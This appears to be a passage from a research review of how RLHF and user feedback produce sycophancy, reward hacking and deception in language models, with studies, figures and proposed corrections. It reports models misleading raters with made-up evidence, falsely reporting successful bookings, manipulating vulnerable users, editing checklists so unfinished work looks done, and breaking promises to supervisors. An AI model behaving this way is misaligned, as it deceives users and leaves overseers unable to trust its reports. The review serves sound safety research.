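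No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and raters also favoured truthful answers. A six-point advantage is small but can still matter. A 56% chance of winning corresponds to 0.24 points of reward. Under the reweighting formula, a trait that adds that much reward would go from appearing in 20% of answers to 74% at β = 10, other things being equal.

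The reward model used to train Claude 2 learned partly from this data. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user who asks for a comment. Sycophantic answers scored higher than corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

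The test behind these figures was severe because a reward model had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts, making the answers unusually persuasive. The bare corrections gave no details, so the 95% may partly reflect a preference for fuller answers. The 45% is better evidence of a preference for sycophancy because those corrections included explanations.

Human raters had similar trouble. Five crowd-workers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with a full correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

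### Mixed effects of optimisation

A reward model that sometimes prefers agreement does not necessarily make a policy more sycophantic overall. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt the user's suggested answer or repeat a wrong attribution. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, repeated wrong attributions and biased feedback both increased. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, so they do not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

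Sycophancy can also remain much too common even after it falls. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception and used the reward model to select one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal reward model that always prefers truthful answers.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer increase. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, using a reward model learned from the same family of Anthropic comparisons. Sycophancy roughly doubled in all three, rising from 34.1% to 67.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the strongest evidence here that classic RLHF can amplify sycophancy. It also fits the evidence from earlier training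 stages, since supervised fine-tuning had already made sycophantic answers common enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

### From rater bias to reward tilt

Shapira and colleagues explain how a bias among raters reaches the policy. Their analysis centres on the reward tilt, which is the average reward of answers that endorse a user's false belief minus the average reward of answers that correct it. Under weak optimisation, a positive tilt makes the policy more sycophantic.

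In the Bradley–Terry formula, the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal the difference between the two rewards. The tilt is the average of these log-odds over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting answers, carry no information about which group scores higher.

Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs while the tilt toward it, measured as the average log-odds, is still negative. Suppose raters compare each of ten agreeing answers with one correction. They prefer each of the first nine to the correction 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41), but they prefer the tenth, which is absurd, only 1% of the time (log-odds of −4.6). Raters prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the tilt is (9 × 0.41 − 4.6)/10, or about −0.09.

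A real reward model does not match raters' choices exactly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. If every probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, the tilt must be positive when the average log-odds exceed the reward model's average error divided by δ(1 − δ). With δ = 0.1 and an error of two percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, which a steady 56% preference for agreement would just exceed.

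To see how common positive tilt is, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief. Public reward models then scored the answers, and the tilt was positive on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Next, they drew fresh answers from another model, without telling it which side to take, and applied best-of-N. As the theory predicts, sycophancy rose with N on prompts with positive tilt and fell on those with negative tilt. Most prompts had negative tilt, which may also explain why optimisation reduced some forms of sycophancy in Sharma's experiments.

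Why raters would favour agreement is less clear. They may find a supportive answer kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if shared misconceptions matter, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce a more sycophantic reward model than independent raters do, but they did not test this. Sharma's crowd-workers had not written the prompts and still made mistakes, so independent rating would probably not remove the bias entirely.

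### Corrections

Of the corrections that follow, only adversarial auditing went through full reinforcement learning against a learned reward model.

Wei and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to reduce sycophancy. They took claims with known answers from 17 public datasets, added a user opinion that agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and trained models to give the correct answer either way. They removed claims that a model could not judge without the user's opinion, because training on those would only have taught it to guess. After this training, Flan-PaLM models repeated users' opinions 4.7 to 10.0% less often. The larger models also stopped endorsing obviously false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but the smallest one began to endorse them every time.

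Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on Wei's work by training a 2-billion-parameter model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The best ones closed roughly a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, and the gains carried over to an unseen benchmark and a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 then wrote about 2,400 training examples for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them brought the checkpoint's combined score on all ten failures to 65%, against 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a reward that favours agreement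 could undo them.

Other corrections change the reward. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation that the reward model scored with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's acknowledgement. Best-of-N sampling then consistently chose less sycophantic answers than it did without the added text, but they did not train a policy with this reward.

Shapira and colleagues derive an agreement penalty λ, which developers would subtract from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its corrections. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ). Agreement keeps its original share when the two groups have equal average weight, so that e^(−βλ) × m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

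λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if m₁ is already the smaller. In the earlier example, where a useless trait adds 1 to the reward, m₁ = e^β × m₀. The penalty is therefore 1 at any β and exactly cancels the gap. In the other example, where a few answers with the trait score 5 and the rest score −1, no penalty is needed at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it has to be about 2.7.

Among policies that do not increase agreement, this penalty gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF optimum. It prevents amplification but leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. It needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and optimisation may exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it, but they cite an earlier best-of-N experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

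Beigi and colleagues designed an auditing method to catch exploitation that nobody has described in advance. One model learns to earn high reward while evading an auditor, a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is genuinely good. The policy then trains on rewards that are scaled down when the auditor rates an answer as less likely to be good. On Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate ended at 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning, and helpfulness was only slightly lower than without the auditor (78.6 against 79.2). A KL penalty left sycophancy at 53.8% and lowered helpfulness by nine points. But the auditor's examples of good answers come from those that raters preferred, after a check against ground truth, and Beigi and colleagues accept that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

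Users can also change the prompt, which requires no training. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 debatable claims, each written both as a question and as statements of varying conviction. Sycophancy scores were 24 percentage points higher for statements than for questions. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since a question expresses less of a view for an answer to agree with. Having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

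Instructions meant to reduce sycophancy are unreliable. *SWAY* (2026) found that they can increase it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user in disputes, while Qwen2.5-7B remained overwhelmingly sycophantic. In *FIGS*, an instruction to put accuracy first cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its rate of the opposite failure, treating users coldly, from 5.5% to 41.8%.

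## Checking whether raters and users are being misled

Tests for length bias and sycophancy cover known faults, but a policy may also learn to make wrong answers look right in ways nobody anticipated. Researchers can detect this by comparing human approval with correctness, before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks with an independent answer key.

Approval can rise while accuracy stays flat because raters recognise more of the correct answers, so this pattern alone does not prove that a model misleads people. The test must therefore also measure the raters' error rate (how often their verdicts disagree with the answer key) and their false positive rate (the share of wrong answers they approve).

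### Approval rose and accuracy did not

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this test on reading comprehension and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long. For each question, the policy had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The programming problems came from APPS, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests (small automatic checks), which averaged 34 per problem.

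For reading, they trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of answers with supporting arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked programs by writing 2.4 simple tests on average, so the reward for the programming policy, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, was 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

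The human study used 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. None of the raters knew whether an output came from the starting model or the trained one, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Rater error | False positives |
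|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely rose in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that both the starting and the trained model got wrong, so the two models are compared on the same questions.

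In programming, approval and rater error rose by almost the same amount. Accuracy was flat, so extra approvals of correct programs would have lowered the error rate. Nearly all of the net increase in approval must therefore have come from wrong programs. For the task-specific reading model, error rose much more than approval, which by the same arithmetic implies that readers also approved fewer correct answers than before.

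Carelessness does not explain the errors, because readers used the full three minutes for both models and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model's arguments contained more convincing made-up evidence, including statistics, and consistently supported one option, whereas the starting model's arguments sometimes switched to the other option halfway through. The trained programming model's code had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so students relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

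When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy improved, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than chance.

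### Missing text in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models scored each argument with only the question and the two options. Without the story, the reward models could not check quotations. The policy received the story, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened text. On those questions, the policy could do little but guess and then defend its guess. When the researchers reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

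They then fixed the experiment that had used the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and wrote new prompts that made the policy reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it.

However, the missing text does not fully explain the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the text again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as training went on. So the new model or prompts had already removed the pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises and accuracy falls. Their summary overstates the case by attributing the hacking entirely to the missing text.

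That pattern is also a narrow criterion, because the wider definition of reward hacking includes a rising reward with accuracy stuck at chance. Wen's central finding was that people approved more wrong answers, and only another human study can show whether the repaired training avoids this. Chandna and colleagues did not run one. They also did not retrain the programming models, although they found that the code had cut about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

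Wen's team replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model, because real raters also work with limited information and cannot check a long passage in a short time. This reasonably justifies a weak reward model, but it is a less convincing reason to cut the text given to the policy. Someone who asks a chatbot about a document normally supplies it, and a policy without the document cannot earn reward by answering correctly.

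The human errors that Wen's team measured are real, but in the reading experiment, neither the policy nor the reward model could usually identify the right answer during training. The programming result is better evidence because most problem descriptions were intact, but the reward was a fixed rule, so the result does not show what would have happened with a learned reward model.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four tracked kinds of misleading language became more common, including weasel words and unverified claims. This comparison measured the language but didn't test whether people believed it.

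### When users supply the reward

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach models to mislead, and note that this has happened in production systems that learned from users. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

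The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch generally looked good, and the small number of users who were given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

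By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. It published its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, attributing the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account followed on 2 May.

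The A/B test was weak evidence of quality because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its advice improves. The testers' impressions were less precise, but they didn't come from those ratings.

The size of the thumbs signal's contribution is unknown. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a training run with that signal removed. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse.

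OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence against the model is qualitative. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add a trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already studied this incentive in a controlled setting. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, and the trained model learned to report a successful booking or to talk users out of the trip. In another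 task, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit theft. The starting model rarely behaved this way, but the harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training.

Even when only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details and treated everyone else appropriately. The harm would therefore barely show up in an A/B test that averages over all users. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

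These results are hard to apply to real products because the users were simulated. Each vulnerable user's background implied that the person was gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and real users may give weaker cues. The booking result depends less on such cues, because any user who cannot see the tool's output could be deceived by the same lie.

### Exploiting feedback without training

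In-context reward hacking happens through a feedback loop, without changing the model's weights. The model produces an output, which a person, a metric or another model scores or comments on, and the model then revises it with that feedback in its context. If the loop repeats, the output drifts towards whatever raises the score.

Alexander Pan and colleagues studied such loops in 2024. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by a separate team led by Jane Pan (2024), describes the main example from that study, in which a model revised tweets to make them more engaging. Simulated people supplied the judgments. Engagement, the stated goal, did rise, but the tweets also became more toxic as a side effect.

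Jane Pan's team asked whether pursuing higher scores could lower the quality those scores were meant to measure. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge of college application essays, revising each essay five times and scoring it against a written rubric. Human annotators with a background in the humanities scored every version on the same rubric. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

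The shared conversation seems to have caused most of the inflation. The same model without access to the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones. The gap between judge and humans was also no longer statistically significant when the author and judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, and human scores for its later essays rose. A developer who runs such a loop can do a simple check for inflation by having a fresh copy of the judge score the final output without the history. This check will still miss any error the judge makes on a first reading.

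In a feedback loop, a model can also find strategies that it would almost never try on its first attempt. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, showed models their reward after each attempt and asked them to reflect on how to improve. In one task, a high reward required the model to edit a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. GPT-4o-mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of the runs with feedback. The rate reached 97% among the more capable models.

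Honest work could not earn the full reward on these tasks. The experiment therefore shows that feedback helps models find an exploit, but not how often they would choose one when an honest solution is also available. It also shows that a safety test limited to single attempts can miss what the same model does after several rounds of feedback.

### Following the grader itself

Comparing approval with correctness cannot detect a model that gives correct answers only because it expects its grader (the process that scores its outputs) to reward them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

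A policy can exploit a rater's bias without any such belief. It can learn to flatter because flattery was rewarded in training, and it may keep flattering when a new grader penalises flattery. A reward-seeking model would stop as soon as it learned what the new grader preferred. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model is indistinguishable from one that follows its developers' intentions.

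To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues change the belief. They fine-tune one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, according to which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it

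It matters that the grader and users prefer different styles, because a model that learns only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The styles are neutral choices, such as single or double quotation marks. In other pairs of copies, the grader's preference conflicts with that of OpenAI's leadership or with a fictional EU law, which serves as a control.

They tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four coding evaluations. They attribute this to weak training.

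Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. Preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better. The growth was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

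A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty. The rate fell to 9% when the documents described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants finished tasks. For the early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, had similar results.

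Training a model to cheat on tests also strengthened the tendency. After such training, the average grader gap for one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come from one training run, and the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding settings they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be most aware of what earns reward in conversation, but they did not test one.
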